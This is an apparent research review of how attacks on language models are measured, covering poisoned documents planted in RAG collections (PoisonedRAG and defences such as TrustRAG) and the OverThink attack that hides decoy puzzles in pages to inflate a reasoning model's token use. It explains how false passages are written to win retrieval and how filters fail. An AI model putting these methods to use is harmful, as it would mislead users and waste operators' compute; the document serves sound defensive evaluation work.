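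These results are less worrying for measuring attacks than for ranking models by reasoning ability. A model that has learned the method still has to get the facts from the story, so deleting the story should still reduce it to guessing. But a model that had learned to recognise guilty characters from GPT-4's writing style might keep choosing correctly after an attack removed the evidence, as long as enough of the prose remained.

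### Generating new stories

Sprague and colleagues argue that exposure matters less for MuSR than for a fixed set of questions because anyone can rerun the procedure to get new stories. They also expect that better models will be able to write longer stories with more reasoning steps. Collecting new human-written mysteries, by contrast, would be slow and expensive.

This protects well against memorisation, because Nora's guilt cannot be in a model's training data if the software invented her after the training ended. It protects only partly against practice on similar puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues' model improved on stories it had never seen, and such practice would help as much on new stories from the same recipe as on the old ones.

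The quality of new stories also depends on the model that writes them. Sprague and colleagues generated 50 murder mysteries with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 solved 80% of them, about the same as for the originals. But many of the stories had serious reasoning faults. In one, GPT-3.5's evidence that two characters were alone in a kitchen was that one had life insurance and the other was a police officer. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, two open models of the time, could not follow the procedure at all. Current models would presumably do much better.

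Someone still has to check that people can reach the intended answers. When Sprague and colleagues tried to hire online workers to do this, many did very badly in the qualifying rounds, and some appeared to have used ChatGPT to write their explanations. A laboratory that generates new stories for each attack study would have to pay careful readers each time or accept not knowing how many answers are wrong.

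## Poisoned documents and what attack success rate leaves out, 2024 to 2026

For a false document to change a RAG system's answer, the search step has to rank it among the few passages that go into the context. The model then has to prefer its claim to any true passages there and to any stored knowledge of the answer. An attacker therefore writes text that closely matches an expected question and states the wrong answer as fact. For example, a page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia would rank high for a question about Australia's capital and rarely appear for others. *PoisonedRAG* tested 1,000 unrelated questions and found that its false texts appeared in the context for less than 1% of them, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the attack.

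Most studies of these attacks use factual questions from public datasets, and few measure k, the share of those questions a model can already answer correctly.

### How *PoisonedRAG* measured its attack

*PoisonedRAG* used 100 randomly chosen questions with short, specific answers from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO (whose passages come from web pages found with Bing). GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer to each question, and a manual check confirmed that it was wrong. The attack added five false texts per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. For each question, the system gave the model the five best-matching passages.

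On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The lowest rate among the eight models was 88%. But about 96% of the retrieved passages were false, so the models usually had no true passage to compare them with. The researchers also varied how many of the five passages were false.

| Attack success rate (%) by number of false passages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
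|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 64 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| MS-MARCO | 44 | 65 | 84 | 93 | 99 |

For comparison, the researchers measured accuracy with the original, unpoisoned collections. It was 70% on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. They did not report accuracy without documents, so their baseline combines answers that came from the documents with answers the model could have given without them.

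The instructions also favoured the attack, because they required the model to answer from the passages and to say it did not know when the passages lacked the answer. A model that repeated a false answer from the passages was therefore following the instructions. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that a context full of the attacker's text does not test whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence.

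Later studies kept much of this design. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also used 100 short-answer questions per dataset, but planted only one false text per question.

### Whether knowing the answer protected the model

Even without a closed-book test, a success rate near 100% shows that stored knowledge gave little protection, provided the model knew a fair number of the answers. *PoisonedRAG* reports 92 successes in 100 on Natural Questions, based on a manual reading of GPT-4's replies. If GPT-4 could have answered 50 of the questions unaided, and all eight failures were among those 50, the attack still changed the other 42, or 84% of the answers GPT-4 knew. GPT-4 very likely knew more than a handful of the answers, since the questions included who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*. Under attack, it named John Williams instead of Lalo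 Schifrin.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on a defence, reports the missing baseline, accuracy without documents, for other models. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of questions correctly without documents and 26% with one *PoisonedRAG* document in the collection and no defence. The false document must therefore have made the model fail on at least 63% of the questions it could answer from memory. On MS-MARCO, accuracy was 75% without documents and 28% under attack, which gives the same minimum loss.

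When an attack's success rate is lower, it is much harder to tell how often the attack worked on questions the model could already answer. With one false passage among five, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 48% of the time on Natural Questions. If PaLM 2 already knew 70 of the 100 answers, the attack's success rate on those 70 could be anywhere from 26% to 69%. The true passages in the context also make it harder to tell how much the model relied on memory. In one failed attack, GPT-4 correctly named William Chatterton Dix as the author of the carol "What Child Is This?" The researchers credit a true passage that the search had also found, but GPT-4 may have already known the answer. *CPA-RAG* lists both true passages and memorised answers as likely reasons for its own failures.

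Attack results are clearer when questions are split by what the model answered without documents. In the FreshQA study of altered search results, models adopted the false answer less often on questions they had answered correctly without search, but still more than half the time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIT*, similarly divide attacks on fact-checking systems by each model's verdict without retrieval, and describe the relationship between that verdict and attack success as an association rather than a causal effect. Familiar questions may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, such as having more true passages in the collection.

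Selecting questions that a system answers correctly with clean documents does not achieve the same thing. Korn tested GPT-5 mini on 921 Natural Questions items, with one false document in the collection and ten retrieved passages. The attack succeeded on 83.0% of all questions and on 81.9% of those the system had answered correctly before the attack. The two figures are close because the system had answered 92% of the questions correctly, whether from the passages or from memory. The attack therefore succeeded on about 95% of the remaining 74 or so. GPT-5 mini probably knew few of those answers, since it got them wrong even when the search found a correct passage, but these questions are a small and unusual group.

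Stronger models may resist poisoned documents better because they know more. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested five attacks on four cheaper models and four leading ones, and all five worked less well on the leading models. The paper suggests that these models check a false claim against what they know, which is harder when the claim is presented as newer than their knowledge. A model that knows who runs a company can reject a page saying that someone else has always been chief executive, but it cannot rule out that the company appointed a successor last week.

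Korn's results also show that a false document's wording affects how often the attack succeeds. Each question had two versions of the document, both giving the same wrong answer. One was an ordinary contradiction, and the other dismissed other sources as out of date. On questions where the search found both versions, the second had a success rate 32 percentage points higher in the basic system. The dismissal could also have discredited the true passages, so this gap does not prove that models failed to check the claim against memory.

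### Wrong answers the attacker did not choose

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tried to limit the influence of false documents by preventing the words in one retrieved document from affecting how the model interpreted another. In one test, with Llama 8B and 1,000 Natural Questions items, this reduced attack success from 52% to 28%, but accuracy rose only from 20% to 23%. Dekel and colleagues suggest that some answers shifted from the attacker's choice to other wrong answers, which came from genuine documents or the model's memory.

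Some models decline to answer instead. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) sorted replies under five attacks into refusals, answers that repeated a planted claim, and answers that the researchers could not trace to one. GPT-5 mini mostly declined, so its attack success rate was extremely low. Korn used the same model, but the basic system declined to answer only 0.1% of questions under attack, and the attack succeeded on 83.0%. The two studies used different instructions, documents and attacks, and any of these could explain the gap.

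Unfamiliar material does not guarantee a high success rate either. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* concerns UK building rules, where a typical answer is a stair width or a fire-resistance period. With five false passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of 150 questions (22%). A reply counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. This rate is hard to compare with the 97% for *PoisonedRAG*, whose looser rule would count a reply containing both answers.

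### Four matched conditions

A defence can also make a model give the attacker's answer to a question where the attack would otherwise have failed. To detect this, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compare four answers from the same model to each question, using clean and poisoned documents, each with and without the defence. They keep the planted answer the same across all four.

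They call an answer target-positive if it gives the attacker's answer. With poisoned documents, the defence prevents an attack when a target-positive answer becomes negative, and introduces one when a negative answer becomes positive. If P is the share of questions with a prevented attack and J the share with an introduced one, the net reduction is

N = P − J.

A report that mentions only prevented attacks leaves out J.

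Dahal and Xiong tested Llama 3 8B on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using *PoisonedRAG* texts and five retrieved passages. One of their defences was an adapted version of TrustRAG, which they say is not an exact reproduction. On HotpotQA with one false passage per question, this defence prevented the planted answer on 20 questions but introduced it on 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. These counts use string matching, which looks for the planted answer anywhere in the reply.

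| HotpotQA replies containing the planted answer, out of 100 | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean documents | 17 | 29 |
| One false passage per question | 60 | 60 |
| Five false passages per question | 96 | 32 |

The clean row matters because a defence can make answers worse even when there is no attack. Dahal and Xiong call the change in that row H, here an increase of 12 points. They also calculate how much the defence shrinks the effect of poisoning. One false passage raises the count from 17 to 60 without the defence, an increase of 43, and from 29 to 60 with it, an increase of 31. The effect is 12 points smaller, but only because the defended system mentioned the planted answer more often on clean documents. Dahal and Xiong therefore recommend reporting this contrast, N + H, alongside N, H and the total under attack.

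The number of false passages also changes which defence looks best. TrustRAG's first stage searches for groups of suspiciously similar passages, so five false passages give it more to find than one. Other defences make the system decline to answer when the retrieval scores look unusual. One of these measures a gap in the scores, such as the gap that appears when a single false passage matches the question far better than the rest. It stopped 59 of the 60 target answers with one false passage per question and none of the 96 with five. With five, every passage in the context was false, so none stood out.

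### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

String matching explains much of TrustRAG's poor result with one false passage. The defended system gave long replies that often discussed the planted answer to question it. Dahal and Xiong read the replies for all 40 questions whose string-matching result changed with TrustRAG. Of the 20 attacks that TrustRAG appeared to prevent, 16 were genuine cases, in which the model endorsed the planted answer without the defence but not with it. Of the 20 that it appeared to introduce, only 6 were genuine. In the other 14, the defended reply mentioned the planted answer but did not accept it.

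They then used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply endorsed the planted answer. On HotpotQA with one false passage, it found 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with TrustRAG, while the string count was 60 in both cases. The judge was uncertain about another 10 TrustRAG replies, but counting them all as endorsements would raise the total only to 21.

The fall of 24 is larger than the net gain of 10 in the replies the researchers read by hand. If the judge and the researchers agreed, the other 14 came from questions where both replies contained the planted answer, which string matching counts as no change, but only the undefended reply endorsed it.

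The scoring method can also reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions with one false passage, 46 replies contained the planted answer under TrustRAG and 42 under KeywordAgg, a defence that answers from each passage separately and combines the results. However, only 7 replies were judged to endorse the planted answer under TrustRAG, compared with 20 under KeywordAgg. Judged endorsements rose under a third defence, which only told the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

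String matching was a more reasonable choice for *PoisonedRAG*, whose models were told to answer briefly. Even so, it counted as a successful attack one reply in which GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in this one. It also missed a successful attack because the model wrote "two" instead of "2". The gap is larger in Korn's results, where the planted answer appeared in about 92% of the basic system's replies but only 83.0% counted as successful attacks.

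The language-model judge makes mistakes too. In a blind check of 95 replies, it gave a definite verdict on 69 and agreed with the researchers on 64 of those. It did much worse at judging whether answers were correct, reaching no verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's replies to 200 clean HotpotQA questions. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open whether the defence preserves accuracy, so the fall from 35 to 11 does not show that users got more correct answers.

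### Removing the false passages

A reply can contain the planted answer even when the attack didn't cause it. In the table above, this happened for 17 of the 100 HotpotQA questions with clean documents and no defence. Some HotpotQA questions ask the reader to choose between two named people, so a correct reply may mention both. String matching would also find a planted "no" inside "I don't know".

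Dahal and Xiong separate these cases with two definitions. A target answer is newly induced if it appears with the poisoned documents but not with the clean ones. It is injection-dependent if it disappears when they remove the false passages from the poisoned context and ask the question again. They keep the other passages in the same order and add no replacements.

| Target answers out of 100, no defence | HotpotQA, one false passage | HotpotQA, five | Natural Questions, one | Natural Questions, five |
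|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Newly induced | 46 | 79 | 62 | 90 |
| Newly induced and injection-dependent | 45 | 74 | 60 | 87 |

On HotpotQA with one false passage, 14 of the 60 apparent successes also occurred with clean documents, so the usual attack success rate overstates the attack's effect by almost a third. On Natural Questions, only 2 of the 62 apparent successes also occurred with clean documents.

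The system has room for five passages, so a false one that enters usually pushes out a genuine one. A changed answer could therefore result from the false claim or from the loss of useful evidence. The removal test separates these causes by removing the false passage without restoring the genuine one. Nearly all the newly induced answers disappeared, so missing evidence alone rarely led the model to the attacker's answer.

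Missing evidence seemed to make the false claim more effective. With one false passage on HotpotQA, the target answer appeared in responses to 10 of the 21 contexts that had all the supporting passages, 31 of the 57 that had some, and 19 of the 22 that had none. The groups are small, and questions with no supporting passages may be harder for other reasons, but the pattern fits the idea that a false passage works best when the model has no competing evidence.

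### Defences that draw on stored knowledge

Some defences draw on the model's own knowledge. In TrustRAG's second stage, the model first generates text about the question without using the retrieved documents. It then compares this text with the retrieved passages, groups the claims that agree and discards those that seem false or irrelevant. Finally, it answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. Astute RAG, an earlier defence, also combines retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge.

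Such a defence should work best on questions the model can already answer, because the text it writes from memory then supports the correct answer. Asked about a company's internal documents, the model would have nothing useful to write, or might invent something. High accuracy on public questions could therefore overstate how well the defence protects a system that people use for questions the model can't answer from memory.

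Zhou, Lee and colleagues report results without documents, so we can check part of this. The figures below are for Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The attack is *PoisonedRAG* with a single false document.

| Mistral-Nemo accuracy (%) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 57 | 70 | 70 |
| Clean documents, no defence | 78 | 69 | 82 |
| Attack, no defence | 28 | 42 | 52 |
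| Attack, TrustRAG first stage only | 38 | 46 | 50 |
| Attack, both TrustRAG stages | 74 | 67 | 84 |
| Attack, Astute RAG | 60 | 69 | 77 |

TrustRAG scores 67% on Natural Questions under attack, slightly below the 70% the model scores with no documents. A defence that discarded every document would score the same 70%, whatever the attacker wrote. TrustRAG may have used the documents, but its accuracy on this dataset is no evidence that it did. Even clean documents did not raise accuracy on Natural Questions, so it was a poor test of whether a defence preserves the benefit of retrieval.

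The other two datasets give better evidence. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG scored 17 points higher than the model did without documents, so it must have correctly answered at least 17 of the 43 questions per hundred that the model got wrong on its own. On MS-MARCO, it scored 14 points higher than the model alone. Astute RAG beat the model alone by only 3 points on HotpotQA, so stored knowledge could account for nearly all of its accuracy there.

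The second stage produced almost all of TrustRAG's improvement, but memory was not necessarily responsible. The first stage is designed to leave a lone false document for the second stage to handle, so it could not have achieved much here. The second stage also compares the documents with one another, which could expose a false claim even if the model knew nothing about the subject. Running the second stage without the remembered text would show how much the comparison achieves alone.

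Korn calls this problem the parametric knowledge confound and left Astute RAG out of the comparison because of it. All four systems in that study used GPT-5 mini, so they had the same stored knowledge. Counting only questions each system had answered correctly on clean documents, their attack success rates still ranged from 81.9% for the basic system to 24.4% for one that inspects thousands of passages with code. Differences in stored knowledge cannot explain that range, although some designs may let the model use its memory more than others. Korn suggests that a system told to search repeatedly, which had a rate of 43.8%, may rely on memory less. If so, its advantage over the basic system did not come from greater use of memory.

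### Adding a run without context

The four matched conditions do not show which answers the model already knew. Researchers could find out by adding a fifth run with the question and no documents, then report prevented and introduced attacks separately for known and unknown questions. If a defence worked mainly by having the model answer from memory, it would prevent many attacks on known questions and few on the rest.

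The extra run would also help explain why a model answers correctly when an attack fails. If the model could not answer the question unaided, its correct answer probably came from a genuine passage, though it could be a lucky guess. Such answers are the best evidence that a defence removed the false text and kept the useful text.

Newly induced answers would also be easier to interpret. If the model already knew the correct answer, the false passage has overridden that answer in a knowledge conflict, whereas on an unknown question it may only have supplied an answer the model lacked. The user is misled either way, but a defence that uses the model's memory can help only when the model knew the answer.

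Dahal and Xiong's removal test already includes something close to this run. With five false passages on HotpotQA, every retrieved passage was false, so removing them left the model with none. In 5 of the 79 newly induced cases, the reply still contained the planted answer, so the model must have produced it from memory, by guessing or by repeating words in the question. Scoring the same replies for correct answers would give a rough estimate of how often the model could answer correctly from memory. The estimate would cover only the 96 questions on which the attack had produced the planted answer, and the model might decline to answer some of them because its instructions were written for a system with documents.

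A proper no-context run would therefore put every question to the model, with instructions to answer from its own knowledge. To count correct replies that mention the planted answer only to reject it, the run would need the same judged scoring as the other four conditions. For Dahal and Xiong's two datasets, the run would add 200 short replies per model and require no searching or defence.

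## The OverThink slowdown attack, tested on FreshQA and SQuAD and then on MuSR, 2025 to 2026

Kumar and colleagues published the OverThink slowdown attack in February 2025 and have revised their paper at least twice since. The attacker puts a hard, unrelated problem, such as a logic puzzle, into a page that a reasoning model will read. The model often works through the problem before it answers the user's question. It then generates many more reasoning tokens, but its answer usually stays the same.

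The first version of the paper used questions from FreshQA and SQuAD, some of which a model can answer from memory. A revision in early 2026 added MuSR, whose stories are invented, so a model needs the text to answer. Together, the two versions come close to testing the same attack and the same filtering defence on both kinds of question. However, some of the 2026 figures contradict each other, and the datasets differ in much more than whether a model knows the answers.

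### A score for staying on the subject

To go unnoticed, an attacker needs the model's answer to leave out the inserted problem. Kumar and colleagues measure this with a score called contextual correctness. An answer scores 1 if all its claims concern the user's question and the text that belongs with it, 0.5 if it mixes these with material from the inserted problem, and 0 if it concerns only the inserted problem. A language model assigned the scores, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.

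If the user asks for the capital of Australia and the inserted puzzle's answer is 12, "Canberra" scores 1, "Canberra, and the puzzle's answer is 12" scores 0.5, and "12" scores 0. "Sydney" also scores 1 because it answers the user's question, though incorrectly.

Despite its name, the score therefore doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so the paper reports accuracy separately. It also doesn't measure whether the model used the page, since "Canberra" scores 1 whether the model read it or remembered it.

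### Filtering five FreshQA questions

To limit costs and the load on providers' servers, Kumar and colleagues compared four versions of the attack, and defences against them, on only five FreshQA questions, each paired with a Wikipedia article. Two versions inserted a problem tailored to the question, and the other two inserted a general one that could go into any page. For the filtering defence, GPT-4o cut the altered article down to the relevant parts before OpenAI's o1 answered. For a paraphrasing defence, GPT-4o reworded the article instead.

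| o1 on five FreshQA questions | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 7,899 | 751 | 100% |
| Altered article, four versions | 8,237 to 11,320 | 1,711 to 13,555 | 100% |
| Altered article, filtered | 162 to 231 | 346 to 640 | 100% |
| Altered article, paraphrased | 991 to 1,376 | 435 to 8,627 | 100% |

The filtering defence removed more than 97% of the input and reduced o1's reasoning to below its normal level, and o1 still answered every question correctly. But Kumar and colleagues warned that o1 might already have known the answers, and so could have answered correctly even if the filter had removed the relevant text. They left the effect of filtering on the model's performance for future work.

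This caveat matters a great deal with only five questions. GPT-4 answered 69% of FreshQA's never-changing questions from memory in 2023, and the five questions had similarly stable answers. A model with that success rate would answer all five correctly from memory about one time in six, and one with a 90% success rate would do so more than half the time. Tests of four versions of the attack produced 20 correct answers after filtering, but these all concern the same five questions, so they add little evidence about how o1 would do on others.

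The filter may well have worked. A SQuAD paragraph averages about 118 tokens, so 200 tokens is enough for a paragraph that contains the answer, and many FreshQA questions need only one sentence. Someone could have checked by reading the 20 filtered texts.

A demonstration in the 2026 revision has the same limitation. The researchers gave ChatGPT a document and asked who was the first person to land on Mars, a question it could have answered without the document. It answered correctly in 11 seconds with the clean document and in 93 seconds with the altered one.

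### Adding MuSR

Kumar and colleagues added MuSR because models can often answer questions like SQuAD's from memory. They also used the three datasets to study how the length and complexity of the context affect the attack. The 2026 revision tests the general version of the attack on nine models, using 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD and 150 from MuSR.

| Accuracy of nine models (%) | Without attack | With attack | Average change in points |
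|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 97 to 100 | 90 to 100 | −1.2 |
| FreshQA | 60 to 91 | 60 to 95 | −1.0 |
| MuSR murder mysteries | 58 to 80 | 50 to 74 | −5.6 |
| MuSR object placements | 34 to 60 | 30 to 58 | −1.3 |
| MuSR team allocations | 42 to 80 | 40 to 74 | −1.8 |

The SQuAD scores are better evidence that the models kept reading under attack than they might seem. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and scores a under attack. Even if it got every known question right, it must have correctly answered at least

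(a − k) ÷ (1 − k)

of the rest. On SQuAD, o1 scored 100% under attack, so it correctly answered every question it didn't already know, whatever the value of k. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, but a guesser would rarely find the right phrase from a paragraph. The attack evidently left o1 able to use a short passage.

On FreshQA, o1 scored 95% under attack. How strongly this suggests that o1 used the articles depends on its closed-book score, which the paper doesn't report. If o1 already knew 80% of the answers, it must have answered at least three quarters of the remaining questions correctly, but if it knew 95%, it could have reached the same score without using the articles at all.

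If the models haven't seen the MuSR stories before, their accuracy under attack can be compared directly with chance, without a closed-book score. On the murder mysteries, which have two suspects each, o1 scored 72% under attack and GPT-5 scored 74%. Both scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing, so both models were still using the stories.

### Why the slowdown looks largest on SQuAD

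Under the OverThink attack, o1 generated about the same number of tokens on every dataset. Its reasoning increased 46-fold on SQuAD but only sixfold on murder mysteries because it reasoned much less on SQuAD without the attack.

| o1's average reasoning tokens | Without attack | With attack | Added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46× |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13× |
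| Object placements | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10× |
| Team allocations | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6× |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6× |

If a question normally takes b tokens and the inserted problem adds A, the ratio is

(b + A) ÷ b = 1 + A ÷ b.

The ratio is therefore high when the original question is easy, even if the attack adds no more work than usual. SQuAD questions took o1 only about 160 tokens because the answer is a phrase in a short paragraph. If the murder mysteries had also taken about 160 tokens without the attack, a total of 7,710 tokens under attack would have given a ratio of 48.

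The number of added tokens indicates the attack's cost better than the multiplier does. In early 2025, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, including reasoning tokens. At that price, the added reasoning cost about 44 cents per SQuAD question and 38 cents per murder mystery, a much smaller gap than the 46× and 6× multipliers suggest.

The ratio can even be higher where the attack adds fewer tokens. For GPT-5, the ratio was 20 on SQuAD and 5 on team allocations, but the attack added about 2,800 tokens on SQuAD and 5,000 on team allocations. The same thing happened on the five FreshQA questions when Kumar and colleagues varied o1's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons. Low effort had the highest ratio, 14.3, compared with 12.6 for high effort, but the attack added about 4,600 tokens at low effort and 9,400 at high effort.

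In *ExtendAttack*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared OverThink with their own attack on mathematics and programming tasks. The figures below are for OpenAI's o3-mini and count all output tokens.

| o3-mini's average output tokens | Without attack | With OverThink | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6,362 | 9,608 | 1.5× |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 6,467 | 9,927 | 1.5× |
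| BigCodeBench-Complete (programming) | 1,496 | 9,467 | 6.3× |
| HumanEval (programming) | 839 | 9,200 | 11× |

Under attack, the token totals on HumanEval and AIME 2024 are within 8% of each other, but their ratios to baseline differ by a factor of seven. Different baselines can't fully explain this, because the attack added about 8,400 tokens on HumanEval and only about 3,200 on AIME 2024. Perhaps o3-mini spent less effort on the mathematics after working on the inserted problem. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 78.3% to 70.8%, which fits this explanation, though the benchmark has only 30 questions.

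Short baselines can also distort the average within a single dataset. Suppose an attack adds 5,000 tokens to each of two questions, raising one from 100 to 5,100 and the other from 4,900 to 9,900. The total triples, from 5,000 to 15,000. But the individual ratios are 51 and about 2, so their average is 26.5.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, report both kinds of average for an attack that plants self-contradictory documents in a RAG system's collection. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA questions, total reasoning rose 6.9-fold, while the average of the individual ratios was 20.7. To compare slowdown studies, readers need to know which average each one uses and the number of tokens without the attack.

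### DeepSeek-R1's small slowdown on MuSR

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, is an exception to the pattern for o1. Its reasoning rose from 220 tokens to 4,450 on SQuAD, but only from 380 to 710 on murder mysteries. If the attack had added as many tokens there as on SQuAD, the reasoning would have grown about 12-fold. It grew only about 2-fold, so the longer baseline doesn't explain the difference. The increases on the other two MuSR tasks were similarly small.

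Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that R1 resists the attack better on tasks that need soft reasoning. R1 may also do some of its work in its long visible answers, which a count of reasoning tokens leaves out. But even with those answers included, its output rose only from about 910 to 1,210 tokens on the murder mysteries, so the count did not miss a large slowdown.

R1 did not always ignore the inserted problem, though. Its contextual correctness on murder mysteries was 93%, the lowest of the nine models. With 50 questions, that could mean seven answers that mixed the mystery with the inserted problem. R1 may have started on the problem and given up early. Kumar and colleagues saw this in some of the reasoning they examined, where a model wrote that the solution was too long and assumed a result. A user can therefore get an odd answer even when token use rises only slightly,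 and R1 would look safe in a study that reported only the ratio.

It isn't clear why R1 works on the problem in an encyclopedia paragraph but mostly ignores it in a story. The result shows that a slowdown measured on one kind of text may not carry over to another, even for the same model and attack.

The attack also had little effect on OpenAI's o3, which Zhu and colleagues tested on mathematics and programming. The model mostly identified the inserted problem as irrelevant. Its output length rose by about a quarter on each of the two programming tests and fell slightly on AIME 2025.

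### What fifty questions can show

Each MuSR task in the 2026 revision appears to have 50 questions. The revision uses 150 MuSR questions in total, and every accuracy in the main results is an even number, which fits each question counting for two percentage points.

With 50 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Most of the changes in accuracy under attack are smaller than that. For example, o1's accuracy fell from 74% to 72% on murder mysteries and rose from 56% to 64% on team allocations. Neither change is good evidence that the attack affected its accuracy.

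A before-and-after comparison can be more precise than this margin suggests, because the model answers the same questions both times. The precision depends on how many individual answers changed, which the published totals don't show. Claude 3.7 had the largest fall, from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries, a net loss of seven correct answers. If exactly seven answers changed, all from right to wrong, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If eleven went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the figure would be about 12%.

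The results for all nine models suggest that the attack slightly reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and MuSR task and rose in the other six. On murder mysteries, it fell for eight of the nine models, and the average loss was nearly six points. These comparisons aren't independent, since the models presumably answered the same questions and a few awkward stories could affect them all. Still, the pattern casts some doubt on the paper's conclusion that the attack preserves accuracy across all models and datasets.

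Such a loss might not show up on SQuAD or FreshQA, because a model that becomes slightly worse at combining facts can still copy a phrase from a paragraph or remember a well-known answer. The larger loss on murder mysteries could therefore be due to harder reasoning, the lack of a stored answer, or both.

Damage can also go undetected on MuSR because some models did little better than chance before the attack. On object placements, o1 scored 34%, while random guessing would score about 25%. If o1 guessed at random whenever it couldn't solve a question, it solved only about one in eight. An attack that destroyed its ability to read the stories would have lowered its score by about nine points, well within the margin of error.

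GPT-5 scored only 42% on team allocations, where random choice would get 33%. GPT-4 had reached 88.4% in the tests by Sprague and colleagues, who explained the method and gave it a solved example. GPT-5's low score may therefore reflect the instructions more than its ability. A study of attacks should use instructions that let the model do well on clean stories, so that any drop in accuracy under attack can be measured.

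The main results also appear to contain copying errors. For o4-mini, the baselines listed for FreshQA and SQuAD match the published ratios only if they are swapped. Claude 3.7 has identical token counts for object placements and team allocations, although the team-allocation inputs are much shorter for every other model. These errors don't affect the comparison for o1, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

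### Filtering the murder mysteries

Kumar and colleagues also tested the defences on MuSR, again using GPT-4o as the filter. Three existing tools for detecting malicious prompts had failed to flag the altered stories, so filtering and paraphrasing were the only defences that changed the results.

| MuSR defence test | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
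| No attack, no defence | 1,174 | 544 | 60% | 100% |
| General attack, no defence | 1,520 | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| General attack, filtered | 378 | 3,034 | 0% | 0% |
| Tailored attack, filtered | 418 | 454 | 30% | 100% |
| General attack, paraphrased | 348 | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Tailored attack, paraphrased | 668 | 820 | 40% | 100% |

On FreshQA, the filter removed more than 97% of the input without any loss of accuracy. On MuSR, it left text about a third as long as the original input, and accuracy fell to 30% or zero. These results look consistent with stored knowledge having hidden the filter's damage on FreshQA, but the figures need checking before they can support that conclusion.

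The paper's table lists 30% accuracy for the tailored attack after filtering, but the text reports a drop from 60% to 40%. The text also describes the loss as roughly half, which fits 30%. The 40% may have come from the paraphrasing result for the same attack, which is also 40%.

The 100% accuracy under the undefended attack is harder to explain, because inserting an unrelated problem should not raise accuracy from 60%. The token counts in that row match those for o4-mini on murder mysteries in the main results, where its accuracy under attack was 58%. The 100% could be a mistake or come from a smaller sample. The row without an attack doesn't match o4-mini, which used about 390 reasoning tokens and scored 64% on the clean stories. The table doesn't identify the model, so the rows may not all describe the same one.

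The table also omits the number of questions. All six accuracies are multiples of 10%, which suggests a sample of ten. A sample of 20 is less likely but possible. With 50 questions, only one in five possible scores is a multiple of 10%, so 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% all appearing would be a considerable coincidence.

If there were ten questions, the fall from 60% to 30% means a drop from six correct answers to three. A difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time, even if the filter had no effect. With 50 questions, the same percentages would be strong evidence of harm. A fall from six correct answers to none would be unlikely by chance even with ten questions.

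Input lengths suggest that the defence test used only murder mysteries. Its inputs were 1,174 tokens long, and in the main results clean murder mysteries averaged about 1,180 tokens, object placements about 1,010 and team allocations about 700. If so, a model that lost the whole story could still name the right suspect half the time by guessing, and its accuracy would be expected to fall only from 60% to 50%.

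### Two different failures after filtering

Guessing between suspects can't explain the general attack's score of zero. If the sample had ten murder mysteries, a guesser would get them all wrong only once in about 1,000 attempts. Contextual correctness was also zero, so every answer was about the inserted problem rather than the murder. Reasoning stayed above 3,000 tokens. The filter must therefore have kept enough of the inserted problem for the model to work on it, and it probably removed much of the story.

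This contradicts the paper's general statement that the filter effectively removes the inserted problems. Stored knowledge can't hide this kind of failure, because a model that answers a question about Mars with the solution to a puzzle is wrong even if it knows that nobody has landed there. If the filter had failed this way on FreshQA, accuracy would have fallen to zero there too. It didn't, because the filter removed the general attack's problem and o1's reasoning returned to about 580 tokens.

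Only the 30% result for the tailored attack resembles the suspected failure on FreshQA. In that test, the reasoning was slightly shorter than normal and all the answers concerned the story, but most were wrong. This would happen if the filter removed clues the model needed along with the inserted problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such a loss, because the user would see a relevant answer and might not suspect anything.

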